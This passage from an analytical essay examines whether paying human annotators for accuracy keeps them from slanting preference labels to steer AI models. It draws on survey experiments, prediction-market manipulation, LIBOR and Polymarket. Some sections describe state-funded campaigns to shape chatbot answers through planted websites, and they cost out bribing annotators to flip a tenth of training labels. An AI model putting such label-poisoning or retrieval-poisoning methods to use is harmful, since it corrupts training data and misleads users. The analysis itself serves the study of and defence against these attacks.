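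But the developer must be able to tell lies from honest disagreement. Closing the accounts of people who often disagree with their peers would push honest annotators in the minority towards the majority's answer, as paying for matching answers does. Dagens PS mentions a worker who lost an account and $3,000 in unpaid earnings over an accusation of cheating that the worker denied. Annotators who fear the same may well give whatever answer looks safest.

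A given pay gap also matters more to poorer annotators. Outlier advertises up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and up to $180 for American physicians. The $200 is about 27 hours' pay for someone earning $7.50 an hour, but less than two hours' pay for an expert earning $111. An annotator's stake is also measured in money, and people with little money will generally give up less of it for a political goal. A developer could therefore pay the least for honest answers by hiring annotators in poor countries. Those annotators may have no stake in how a model discusses disputes elsewhere, such as American abortion law, but they may also know less about those disputes, and they wouldn't represent the people who have to live with the answers.

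### What outsiders pay to change a chatbot's answers

Governments already spend money to affect what chatbots tell people. The best-documented case is Israel's contract with Clock Tower X, a firm owned by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract was originally worth $6 million and included websites "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations." Siasat's *Israel is paying millions to influence what AI tells you about Gaza*, which summarises a Drop Site News investigation, reports that the payments have since tripled to $4.5 million a month and that the contract is now worth $46.5 million in total.

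Only part of that money is for chatbots. IBTimes UK's *Israel Pays Trump's Ex-Campaign Chief $46.5M to Shape What ChatGPT Says* notes that both parties call the work public diplomacy and digital communications, and neither has described it as an attempt to manipulate AI systems. Siasat's *Israel seeks to influence AI responses on Gaza* reports that the advertising agency Piro has a smaller, narrower contract, worth $100,000, to create and distribute material about Israel, and that Politico's tests found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing this material. Piro's filing with the US government doesn't mention influencing AI models either.

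Drop Site's tests found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot drew on Clock Tower X's websites, and that Perplexity cited one of them as its top source for a one-word answer in favour of closer military ties. But in *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Washington Examiner reporters couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites.

Russia also appears to have had some success. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), about 70% of the answers it counted for each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Honest annotators wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat what it finds there, whatever answers its training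 labels favoured.

Israel's contract is worth nearly half the worked case's $100 million, though it covers more than chatbots, so a single government may value a change in what chatbots say at tens of millions of dollars. A sponsor with that much at stake could pay ordinary annotators to lie instead of looking for ones who shared its views, and it would only have to make up the pay they lost.

In the worked case, flipping a tenth of the 10 million labels costs annotators $200,000 in lost pay. If the developer raises everyone's pay fivefold, that loss rises to $1 million, about a week of Clock Tower X's fee. The sponsor would also have to find willing annotators, compensate them for the risk of losing their accounts, and take their word that they had flipped the labels. Perhaps for these reasons, the reported campaigns paid for websites rather than annotators. But the developer pays for every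 label, while a sponsor pays only for the ones it wants flipped, so each extra dollar the developer spends on higher pay adds only about 6 cents to the cost of getting that tenth flipped.

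## Does money make people with strong views report honestly?

For two decades, political scientists have offered money to people with strong views to find out whether Democrats and Republicans really disagree about facts or only say they do in surveys. These experiments did not involve training models, but they are the closest thing to a test of whether pay can outweigh a political motive to report falsely.

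### What a dollar does to a partisan answer

Supporters of the American president's party usually describe the economy as healthier than its opponents do. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested how much of that difference remains when people are paid for correct answers. They surveyed national samples in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president, and asked each person five questions with official answers, such as the unemployment rate or the size of the federal debt. A random group earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. A time limit made it hard to look up the answers.

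The researchers called an error congenial if it flattered the respondent's party and uncongenial if it did the opposite. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the figures were 34.8% and 28.7%, a bias of 6.1 points, so payment removed nearly half the bias.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran similar experiments in 2008 and 2012 for *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Prior and colleagues estimate that the partisan gap in those experiments fell by slightly more than half. In the second experiment, Bullock and colleagues offered between 10 cents and $1 for a correct answer. They also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know, which narrowed the gap further.

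The largest effect comes from *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026), a preliminary paper on inflation forecasts, where nobody can look up the answer. Rholes and Wabitsch surveyed about 1,000 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election and about 1,000 two months after the inauguration, about half of whom had also taken the first survey. Among respondents paid a flat fee, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% to 11.62% between the surveys, and Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Other respondents could earn up to $10, paid a year later, depending on how accurate their forecast was. The researchers set the payments so that the two payment groups would earn about the same on average and only the link to accuracy would differ. Paying for accuracy cut the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%.

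According to *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, a summary of Matthew Graham's 2026 reanalysis of 44 American studies, treatments meant to curb partisan answers shrink the measured partisan gap by about 25% on average. Payments for correct answers shrink it by about a third. The effect also depends on the subject. When researchers paid Americans for correct answers about COVID-19 in July 2020, the answers barely changed. When others asked conservatives and liberals about claims whose truth only experts would know, 66% to 78% of the difference between the two groups remained, even though the payments were larger than in earlier studies.

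### Did the money stop lies or improve thinking?

Suppose a Republican taking a survey under a Democratic president says that unemployment is rising when it is falling. She may know the truth and say otherwise to criticise the president. Or she may not know, and assume that unemployment must be rising under a bad president. Paying her for correct answers gives her a motive to stop lying in the first case and to think harder in the second. An annotator who makes the second kind of mistake is biased but honest, and her stake in the model doesn't cause the mistake.

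Some partisans lie. After Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration, Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of his crowd and Barack Obama's and asked which had more people. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, which was plainly smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. The answers couldn't affect anything, so the Republicans who chose Trump's crowd presumably enjoyed doing so.

It is harder to say how much of the effect of payment comes from stopping lies. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let people search for information before they answered. Paying for correct answers cut the partisan gap by about a third without changing which sources people chose, which suggests that some people had been misreporting. Prior and colleagues found that incentives reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but made no difference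 to those who knew little. Lying could explain this, since only someone who knows the truth can hide it, but knowledgeable people are also better able to correct a lazy guess.

Other evidence suggests that partisans answer sincerely. If they lie to support their side, the effect should be greatest among the strongest partisans, and Graham found no sign of that. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes another study, in which Graham concluded that the parties' reversal on the economy after the 2024 election reflected real differences in judgement. Rholes and Wabitsch, however, studied the same change of president and attribute most of the disagreement about inflation to insincere answers. The two findings may be compatible, because a general opinion of the economy leaves more room for honest disagreement than a forecast of one number.

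In the 2008 survey, asking people to be accurate reduced bias about as much as paying them did. Prior and colleagues gave a third group no money, only a message that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. Bias was 9.9 points in the untreated group, 3.8 among people offered $2 an answer and 3.4 among those who got the message. If respondents had been weighing money against the pleasure of helping their party, the message should have done little. The quadratic rule also predicts that doubling the payment halves the shading, but on Graham's reading, neither of the two experiments that varied the size of the payment showed convincingly that larger ones work better. The payments may have worked mainly because people took them as a sign that the researchers wanted facts and not opinions.

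A developer could get that benefit almost free by writing clear instructions. But in that case, the experiments provide little evidence about how much money it would take to outweigh an annotator's real stake in the trained model.

### Answers that changed nothing

The people in these surveys had almost no influence, because the researchers averaged each person's answers with hundreds or thousands of others and no policy depended on the result. Prior and colleagues mention that some respondents may misreport to sway public opinion, but one answer could hardly have done so. So the payment usually had to outweigh only the pleasure of saying something partisan.

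That pleasure may be worth very little. If someone thinks the answer she dislikes is right with probability 0.7 and the one she likes with probability 0.3, a payment of $1 for a correct answer means that honesty earns her 40 cents more on average. That is enough unless giving the answer she likes is worth more than 40 cents to her. The public-spirited annotator in the earlier example valued each false label at $1, so the same payment would leave her 60 cents short, before counting any pleasure she took in the answer.

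Political wording may also weaken the effect of accuracy incentives. Prior and colleagues added a reference to President Bush to the questions for a random half of the 2008 sample, and the effect dropped by about half. The difference could have been due to chance. Annotators who compare answers about abortion or a war see political cues in every question.

The surveys could also pay people for matching an official answer, which a developer that pays annotators for matching a peer does not have. This matters because payments can reward the wrong thing. In experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying people to judge political headlines correctly reduced partisan bias by about 30%. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell. An annotator who expects her peers to share her politics faces something close to the second scheme,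 even if the developer meant to reward accuracy.

*Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a review of this research, finds the evidence for insincere answers limited and ambiguous. It also questions the hope that people who misreport in surveys will act on their true beliefs elsewhere. The loyalty that leads someone to misreport in a survey may also guide her when the consequences are real. An annotator's labels have real consequences, so loyalty gives her more reason to misreport than it would in a survey.

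### Stakes that people refuse to price

The calculations so far put a dollar value on the annotator's stake. Psychologists have found that people resist putting a price on some of their values, and that an offer of money can make them less willing to compromise.

Philip Tetlock calls such values sacred and the exchanges that offend them taboo trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator choosing between saving a child's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Readers condemned him for choosing the money, but they also thought less of him if he chose the child after long deliberation. When he had to choose between two children, they respected him more for taking his time, so their objection was to comparing a life with money rather than to hard choices in general.

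Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict*, presented Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students with hypothetical peace deals that required a compromise over an issue such as land or the refugees' right of return. One version added a material benefit, such as money, for the participant's side. Another added a symbolic concession by the other side over something it held sacred. Among people who treated the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the symbolic concession reduced them.

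The simplest way to put this into the model is to let the stake grow with the payment. Suppose a false label is worth w to an annotator, and each extra dollar of pay gap makes honesty feel like a sale, which costs her k dollars in discomfort. With a pay gap of D, she tells the truth only if

D > w + kD, which means D > w/(1 − k).

If w is 10 cents and k is zero, a pay gap just over 10 cents is enough for honest reporting. The gap must exceed 20 cents at k = 0.5 and $1 at k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, no payment works. When k is above 1, raising pay makes lying more attractive, which also happens when a large enough bloc always reports one answer.

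The paid surveys show no such backlash on average, and there are good reasons to expect less of it in annotation. Ginges and colleagues offered people something in exchange for giving up a claim, whereas an annotator paid for accuracy doesn't have to give up anything and can take the money without feeling that she has sold her beliefs. A payment for matching the majority's label on abortion might feel different, because she earns it by endorsing a view she may find abhorrent. Tetlock also argues that people often accept a trade they had called unthinkable once someone describes it in less offensive terms, so people would probably compromise on some values that look sacred if they were paid enough.

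Some annotators may regard honesty as sacred. They would tell the truth even if honesty paid no more than lying, and a sponsor who offered them money to flip labels might only make them more determined to refuse.

### People whose ratings do something

Community Notes on X provides evidence about people who know that their ratings matter. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to all users only if its ratings meet a set standard. X doesn't pay the volunteers, so they have other reasons to take part.

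Twitter launched the programme in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) analysed its early data in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* and found that the partisanship of the people involved predicted judgements far better than the content of the posts and notes did. Participants were more likely to write critical notes on posts by the other side and to rate the other side's notes as unhelpful.

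They may still have been honest. A Democrat who rates a Republican's note unhelpful may sincerely think it is misleading, and she may be right. She may also choose to check only Republicans' posts and judge each one honestly. A developer that lets annotators choose their tasks would face the same selection bias, and paying for truthful labels wouldn't fix it, because the bias comes from which questions get answered.

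The programme's designers responded by changing how they count ratings. The formula predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + h_u + h_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is the average rating, h_u is how generous the user is, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the system learns from the ratings. The last term absorbs approval that comes from shared views. What remains is h_n, the note's helpfulness to people of different views, and X generally shows the note if this reaches 0.40. Extra ratings from one side mostly move f_n, so they help a note much less than they would in a simple vote.

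This makes it harder to promote a partisan note, but it does not stop a group from blocking a helpful one. Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated the system and found that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes even without an attack. When 5% to 20% of raters acted strategically, they could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Because the raters were simulated, the result does not measure how often real groups have tried this. The low end of that range is well below the 29% bloc that made peer-matching pay reward the wrong answer in the running example, although the two systems use ratings differently.

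Some AI developers have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes the behavior it intends for its models, and revised parts of the document. OpenAI's staff chose the changes, so a participant could influence the model only by persuading them.

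An earlier exercise gave participants a more direct way to influence a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. On average, each person cast about 0.1% of the votes, ten times the share of labels that the annotator in the worked case supplied.

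Neither organisation tied participants' pay to their answers, and neither had reason to, because participants held what Coyne calls authority. A participant who wanted the chatbot to share her politics was entitled to vote that way. How honest such an exercise is depends less on pay than on who takes part, because a sample that leans one way will produce rules that lean the same way.

### What annotation data can reveal about lying

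None of this research documents a paid annotator mislabelling outputs to steer a model, but nearly all of it studied survey respondents or volunteers, so it was unlikely to find one. Dishonest annotators have no reason to confess, and developers rarely publish individual annotators' labels. The lack of a known case is some evidence against crude steering on a large scale, which colleagues or auditors might notice, but very little evidence against a few people slanting their answers on a few subjects.

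In the running example, such a person could be hard to detect. Suppose an annotator supplies 1,000 labels, 100 of them on politics. On those 100 she always picks the answer that favours her party, which contradicts her honest judgement half the time. She therefore lies on 50 labels, which lowers her overall agreement with her peers only from 70% to 68%. About 8% of honest annotators would score that low by chance.

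Her political labels look much stranger. She agrees with her peers on 50% of them, more than four standard deviations below the expected 70%. But an honest annotator with unusual politics could have the same score, so the developer can't tell from it whether she is lying.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks that separate real preferences from answers people make up on the spot. The developer repeats a question in a later session, rewords it, or changes the order of the answers, and sees whether the annotator's choice stays the same. When the checks were applied to two existing datasets, filtering out the least consistent annotators shifted the average harm rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These checks should catch people who answer at random or have no opinion, but they don't show whether people with strong views report honestly.

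Consistency checks would not catch a determined partisan. She always favours the same side, so her answers are consistent across sessions and related questions. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' classification, her answers would look like genuine preferences, which they recommend using for training. Filtering could even help her, because if it removes a fifth of the labels and keeps all of hers, her share of the remaining labels rises by a quarter.

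To separate lies from honest disagreement, the developer would have to change the annotators' reason to lie and see whether their labels change. It could truthfully tell a random half of its annotators that it will train a model on their labels, and the other half that it will use theirs only for research, not for training. Honest disagreement should be about the same in both groups. If liberal and conservative annotators were further apart when their labels were used for training, at least some of them would probably be trying to steer the model. If they were closer together, the extra responsibility may have made them more careful. Varying the pay as well would show how much money it takes to close any gap caused by the chance to influence the model, which none of the paid surveys could measure.

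## Have interested parties distorted paid forecasts in practice?

People with a stake in a forecast have often tried to distort it. According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), politicians have bet on themselves to make their victory look more likely, and someone tried to move prices in a market on the 1999 Berlin state election. Such attempts do the most harm when nobody else can make money by correcting the forecast.

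### How a manipulator could make prices more accurate

Prices in a prediction market serve as forecasts, as in Hanson's decision markets, but need not guide a decision. A manipulator is a trader who has her own reasons for wanting a particular price. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue that her trades can make the price more accurate, because she loses money to better-informed traders, which gives others a reason to become informed.

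They adapt a model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which some traders know what a contract is worth and others trade for unrelated reasons. The price setter sees only the total of all orders, so informed traders can profit because the other orders hide theirs. A manipulator's orders hide the informed traders' orders further.

The standard version of Kyle's model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a contract's true value typically differs from its opening price by 20 cents, and uninformed orders typically add up to a net 100 contracts. If N traders learn the true value, each expects to earn $20/(√N × (N + 1)), and their trading removes N/(N + 1) of the uncertainty, measured as variance. If learning the value costs $4.50, two traders will do it, since each earns $4.71 and a third would reduce that to $2.89. Their trading removes two thirds of the uncertainty. If a manipulator doubles the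 typical uninformed total to 200 contracts, profits double for any given N. Three traders will then learn the value, since each earns $5.77 and a fourth would reduce that to $4.00, and their trading removes three quarters of the uncertainty.

This works only if the other traders can't predict which way the manipulator will push. If they know she adds five cents on average, they subtract five cents, so her average target has no effect on the price. Only the unpredictable part of her trading attracts informed traders. An earlier draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), also assumes that traders are risk-neutral. In practice, the other traders also need enough money to trade against her.

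In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham (2014) point out that traders in the model know the average and spread of the manipulator's possible targets, and that the result concerns average accuracy. The result doesn't cover markets that pay traders for improving a forecast's score, such as the earlier market on solar and wind power.

### When other traders don't know who has a stake

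A trader can gain from a false forecast if it misleads someone she will trade with later. *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives* (Dimitrov and Sami, 2010) studies a trader who receives a proper score for her forecast and can then bet against a person who relied on it. In equilibrium, her forecast is only as informative as if she had seen a noisier version of her evidence.

The damage may be smaller if everyone knows about the trader's outside stake. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao, Goldstein and Kash, 2015) shows that an interested trader can sometimes prove she has good news by making a forecast so high that a trader without good news would lose too much money by copying it.

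Suppose a trader would put the probability at 0.6 after good news and 0.4 after bad news. She receives a quadratic score with a weight of $100, and each percentage point on the final price is worth 45 cents to her. If she has bad news and says 0.6, she loses $4 in expected score but gains $9 if the next trader believes her, so the next trader won't believe a forecast of 0.6. If she says 0.7 instead, she loses $9 in expected score, which cancels the $9 she would gain by convincing the next trader that she had good news. If she has good news, saying 0.7 loses her only $1, and the next trader will understand the exaggeration and set the price at the correct 0.6.

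If each percentage point were worth more than $1.80 to her, even claiming certainty would not prove that she had good news. The arrangement can also fail when the next trader doesn't know whether she has a stake. Honest traders with good news say 0.6, so an interested trader with bad news can pass for one of them by saying the same.

Huang and Shoham consider a manipulator who doesn't care about trading profits. Their example is an assistant professor awaiting a tenure decision, who wants a market to predict many citations for his paper. If the other trader knows he is a manipulator, she ignores him. If she suspects nothing, he claims to have seen the most favorable evidence possible. If she is unsure, he varies his claims among the few most favorable ones, because always making the most extreme claim could give him away.

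They suggest limiting how far each trade can move the price. Honest traders then usually reach the price they believe in before the manipulator reaches his, and the organiser can stop the market at that point. In their simulations, stopping then often gave a better forecast than letting trading continue. But the method relies on the manipulator wanting an extreme price, and an annotator who flips a few close calls doesn't stand out in the same way.

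### Experiments with paid manipulators

The Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* says laboratory and field evidence confirms that manipulators don't hurt accuracy. In one of the laboratory experiments, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some traders a bonus based on the median market price, and the bonus didn't make prices less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, found the opposite with what they call single-minded, well-funded manipulators. In their experiment, forecasters watched the trading without taking part, then made costly investments based on what they saw. Without manipulators, prices were imperfect but improved the forecasters' decisions, whereas with manipulators they contained no useful information. Forecasters who were new to the task did worse still, and their forecasts tended to be wrong in the manipulators'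 favour or otherwise negatively related to the truth.

In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan studied whether decision makers would trust such prices. Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers, who played 14 rounds. In each round, one of three states was true. Half the traders could rule out one false state and the other half could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. They traded three contracts, each paying 10 pence if its state was true. The managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. If the round counted for payment, they gained £4 for the policy that matched the true state, lost £4 for a wrong one, and gained £1 for keeping the status quo.

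In some rounds, two of the eight traders stood to gain £10 if the managers chose a particular wrong policy and to lose £4 if they chose the right one. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, the honest participants knew only that there was a 50% chance that they were.

| Manipulators present? | Did everyone know? | True state had the highest price | Managers chose the right policy |
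|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 93% | 93% |
| No | No | 95% | 76% |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 59% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 43% |

The second row shows that suspicion alone did harm. Prices were as informative as before, but managers who feared manipulation often ignored them. Always following the highest price would have earned them £3.74 a round on average, but their actual votes were worth £2.37. When manipulators were present, following the price would still have earned managers more than keeping the status quo, but they often voted against the price and did worse than if they had ignored the market. A developer that distrusts its annotators could make the same mistake by discarding labels that are mostly honest.

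In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (2017), Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel tested people with no outside interest in the decision. Participants recruited online saw two urns, each with 100 balls, of which 32 or 68 were black. They knew the contents and traded in a market for each urn. A computer then drew a ball from one urn and cancelled the bets on the other, so a trader could sometimes earn more by steering the computer to the worse urn. The researchers estimate that manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading on average.

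The experiment with one trader per market had 398 participants. In rounds where lying paid, the combined error of the two prices was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns regardless of price, and almost 6 points larger when it always chose the urn with the higher price. Over all rounds, the worse urn had the higher price 17% of the time in the first case and 22% in the second. Some people clearly manipulated prices, though many passed up the chance. In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation. They conclude that a second trader eliminates it, because that trader can profit by correcting a false price.

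That conclusion is too strong, because the paired experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 6 points found among single traders. In that experiment, the estimated effect of giving traders a reason to manipulate was −0.6 points, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Teschner and colleagues also tested a computer that chose partly at random, as theory recommends. Participants manipulated just as much, and the computer chose the worse urn 40% of the time. But randomness barely changes the incentive to lie unless the payer also divides each score by the probability that the action would be chosen, and the description of the experiment doesn't include this step.

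### Moving prices for less than two dollars

Rasooly and Rozzi ran the largest test in real markets on Manifold, a website where anyone can open a market on almost anything. Its users trade in a currency that they could convert into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers placed bets at random across 817 markets. They raised the price by five percentage points in about a third of the markets, lowered it by five in another third, and left the rest alone. They excluded markets where moving the price this far would have cost more than $2.

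The bets created a gap of ten points between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. In markets with many traders it shrank by 33% in a week, compared with 17% in markets with few. For questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, it shrank by 47%, compared with 23% for other questions, though this difference could be due to chance.

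Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets, moving each price by four points at an average cost of $15.72 a market. Prices again recovered only part of the way over the next six days. They seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure, and the difference may only reflect how active the markets were. Among markets with any trading in the 24 hours before the bet, prices recovered about 43% of the way in the dollar markets and 51% in the original ones.

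The researchers had no stake in the answers and chose the direction of each bet at random. They suspect a real manipulator could do more by betting repeatedly in one market.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to how much money traders could make by correcting a false price, and who had the cash to do it.

Traders on Manifold could earn very little by correcting a manipulated price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's basic simulation, a market starts at 50% with 1,000 shares on each side. Under their pricing formula, raising the price to 55% costs about $1.06, and the buyer gets shares worth about $1.01 if 50% was the right probability, so the manipulation costs five cents on average. Another trader who knows that 50% is right earns the same five cents by moving the price back. Few people would research a question for five cents, and many instead treat the current price as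 evidence. In the simulations, the more weight traders give to the current price, the longer a wrong price lasts.

At a racetrack, by contrast, bettors have other races to compare and plenty of money at stake. When Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and then cancelled them, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that bettors broadly agreed about what the odds should be, which makes false odds easy to recognise.

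In Choo and colleagues' experiment, the honest traders could not have stopped determined manipulators. The six of them held 30 contracts on the false state that the manipulators favoured, and nobody could sell contracts they didn't own. The two manipulators had £4 in cash between them, enough to buy all 30 at 13 pence each, though a contract would pay only 10 pence even if the state were true. In practice they mostly obscured the truth, and the contract on the false state seldom became clearly the most expensive. A manipulator could lose at most £2.50 by trading, but she stood to gain £14 if the managers chose her favourite wrong policy instead of the right one. On average she ended a round with about £6 to £6.70, including her basic pay, compared with £2.50 if she had done nothing and the managers had chosen the right policy.

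The studies also measure different things. Hanson and Oprea ask whether prices are more accurate on average after informed traders have had time to respond, while Choo and colleagues ask whether a group makes the right decision after two minutes of trading. Prices can become more accurate on average and the group can still decide wrongly, particularly if the decision maker can't tell accurate prices from inaccurate ones.

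In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) had a record of every trade over two years in a market on the 2012 presidential election. According to Teschner and colleagues, Rothschild and Sethi think a decision maker who sees individual trades, and not only the final price, can identify manipulation fairly easily. The managers in Choo and colleagues' study saw every transaction price, but they were better at noticing that something was wrong than at working out what to do about it.

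### When the reports settle the bets

Traders can correct a false forecast only if the contract pays according to what really happens. If it pays according to the false reports, a trader who knows the truth has nothing to gain by betting on it.

For decades, an interest rate called LIBOR determined payments on trillions of dollars of loans and financial contracts. Each morning, large banks stated the rate at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. In the mid-2000s, 16 banks did this for the dollar rate. The organisers dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the rest.

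Nobody paid the banks for accuracy or routinely compared their answers with actual loans, but the banks could profit from lying because they also held contracts that paid according to LIBOR. On $10 billion of contracts with quarterly payments, raising the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point was worth $250,000. LIBOR was the average of the middle eight answers, so a bank whose answer stayed among them could earn an eighth of that, or $31,250, by raising its answer a hundredth of a point.

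Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays in 2012 after finding that traders had asked the staff who submitted its dollar Libor rate for favorable submissions at least 173 times between 2005 and 2009. One trader offered coffee in return. The staff evidently gained little from either lying or telling the truth. Libor's calculation dropped the extreme submissions, which limited what a single bank could do, but some of the requests came from traders at other banks.

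Barclays also had a reason to lie that was unrelated to its trades. The organisers published each bank's answer, and during the financial crisis a high answer suggested that other banks thought the bank giving it might fail. Barclays therefore gave answers that were too low. It paid about $450 million in penalties to British and American authorities, so lying was not worth it in the end, but the penalties came years later.

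Someone who knew that LIBOR was too high could not profit from it, because contracts paid according to the published rate, not the rate at which banks really borrowed. The right answer was also often unclear, and a bank could sometimes choose from several defensible rates, as an annotator can when two answers are nearly equal. In 2025, Britain's Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, because the trial judge had in effect told the jury that a rate chosen to help the bank's trades could not be honest. The court ruled that the jury should have decided this.

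Polymarket, a large betting site that uses cryptocurrency, had a similar problem in March 2025. Traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Holders of a token called UMA vote on disputed results, and they decided that the answer was yes, although the two countries had not signed a deal. Users accused one large holder of casting about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote, to win their own bets. Nobody has publicly proved that the holder had such bets. Polymarket said the result was not what it had expected but refused to issue refunds.

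UMA rewards holders for voting with the majority and takes 0.1% of the tokens they have committed to voting if they vote against it. For someone who had committed 5 million tokens, worth a little over $1 each at the time, the penalty would be roughly $6,000. A yes contract had cost about 9 cents shortly before the vote. A hypothetical $50,000 bet at that price would have made a profit of about $500,000 when the answer became yes, more than 80 times the penalty.

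The penalty also falls only on the losing side, so honest voters pay it if the liars win the vote. An honest voter who expects to lose therefore has a reason to vote with the majority, just as an annotator has a reason to match a large enough bloc that always reports one answer.

The main protection is the value of the tokens. Someone with 5 million tokens would lose about $600,000 if a scandal cut the token price by 10%, slightly more than the profit in the example. This deters a large holder from small frauds, but the deterrent is weaker when the bets are large compared with the holder's tokens. A trader who was certain that Ukraine had not signed could not protect the forecast by betting on that, because the contract paid according to the vote.

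### Nobody profits by correcting a false label

Annotators also have no way to bet against a false report. An annotator who suspects that someone is slanting political labels usually can't even see those labels. She could offset some of them by exaggerating in the other direction, but this would cost her money and add false labels of her own.

In a prediction market, a manipulator's losses go to the people who correct her, so an honest trader wants to trade with a liar. In the worked case, the annotator who flips 1,000 labels gives up $200 in expected pay, but nobody earns that $200 by finding her lies, because the developer just pays her less. Under peer matching, her lies also cost an honest annotator 20 cents on average each time the developer compares the honest annotator's label with a flipped one.

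## Could annotators be charged for their influence instead?

When the public-spirited annotator in the worked case flips her labels, she moves the model away from what other people want without compensating them. The developer could let her influence the model and charge her for it. Economists' standard method for setting the charge is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973. The organiser asks each person how much they value each possible outcome, picks the outcome with the highest total value, and charges each person for the value everyone else loses because that person took part.

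### Charging for what other people lose

Suppose a developer has to choose between behaviours A and B, and asks three annotators what the choice is worth to them. Ana would pay $30 to get A, while Ben would pay $20 and Cara $5 to get B. A is worth $30 in total and B is worth $25, so the developer chooses A.

If Ana had stayed away, the developer would have chosen B. Her participation costs Ben and Cara $25, so she pays the developer $25 and comes out $5 ahead. A would still have won if either Ben or Cara had stayed away, so they pay nothing.

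Exaggerating doesn't help any of them. If Ana claims $300, she still pays $25, because her charge depends only on Ben's and Cara's answers. If A were worth only $20 to her, she could win by claiming $26, but she would pay $25. Ben could get B by claiming more than $25, but he would then owe $25, which is Ana's loss minus Cara's gain, for a result worth $20 to him. Cara could get B by claiming more than $10, but she would pay $10 for a result worth $5 to her.

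Unlike the evaluator in the shipping example, Ana has no reason to lie about her stake. Honesty is her best choice whatever Ben and Cara say, which peer prediction can't guarantee.

### Can the developer avoid taking money from annotators?

At the running example's rate of $21 an hour, an annotator who worked for an hour and owed $25 would lose $4 overall. The developer can prevent this by also paying her a fee that doesn't depend on her answer. To guarantee that she never owes anything, the fee must be at least the amount by which the other people's answers favour one side, since that is the most VCG could charge her.

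Ana's $25 fee cancels her charge. Ben gets $25 because Ana's and Cara's answers together favour A by $25, and Cara gets $10 because Ana's and Ben's together favour A by $10. The developer pays $35 in total to make a choice that is worth $5 more to the three of them than the alternative.

The cost rises quickly with the size of the pool. If 55 annotators would each pay $10 for A and 45 would each pay $10 for B, the fees come to $9,900 for a choice worth $100. The developer could avoid the fees by capping claims at $50, because nobody could then change this result alone, so nobody could owe anything. But the cap would also prevent people who care more than that from showing it.

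### Charges for training a language model

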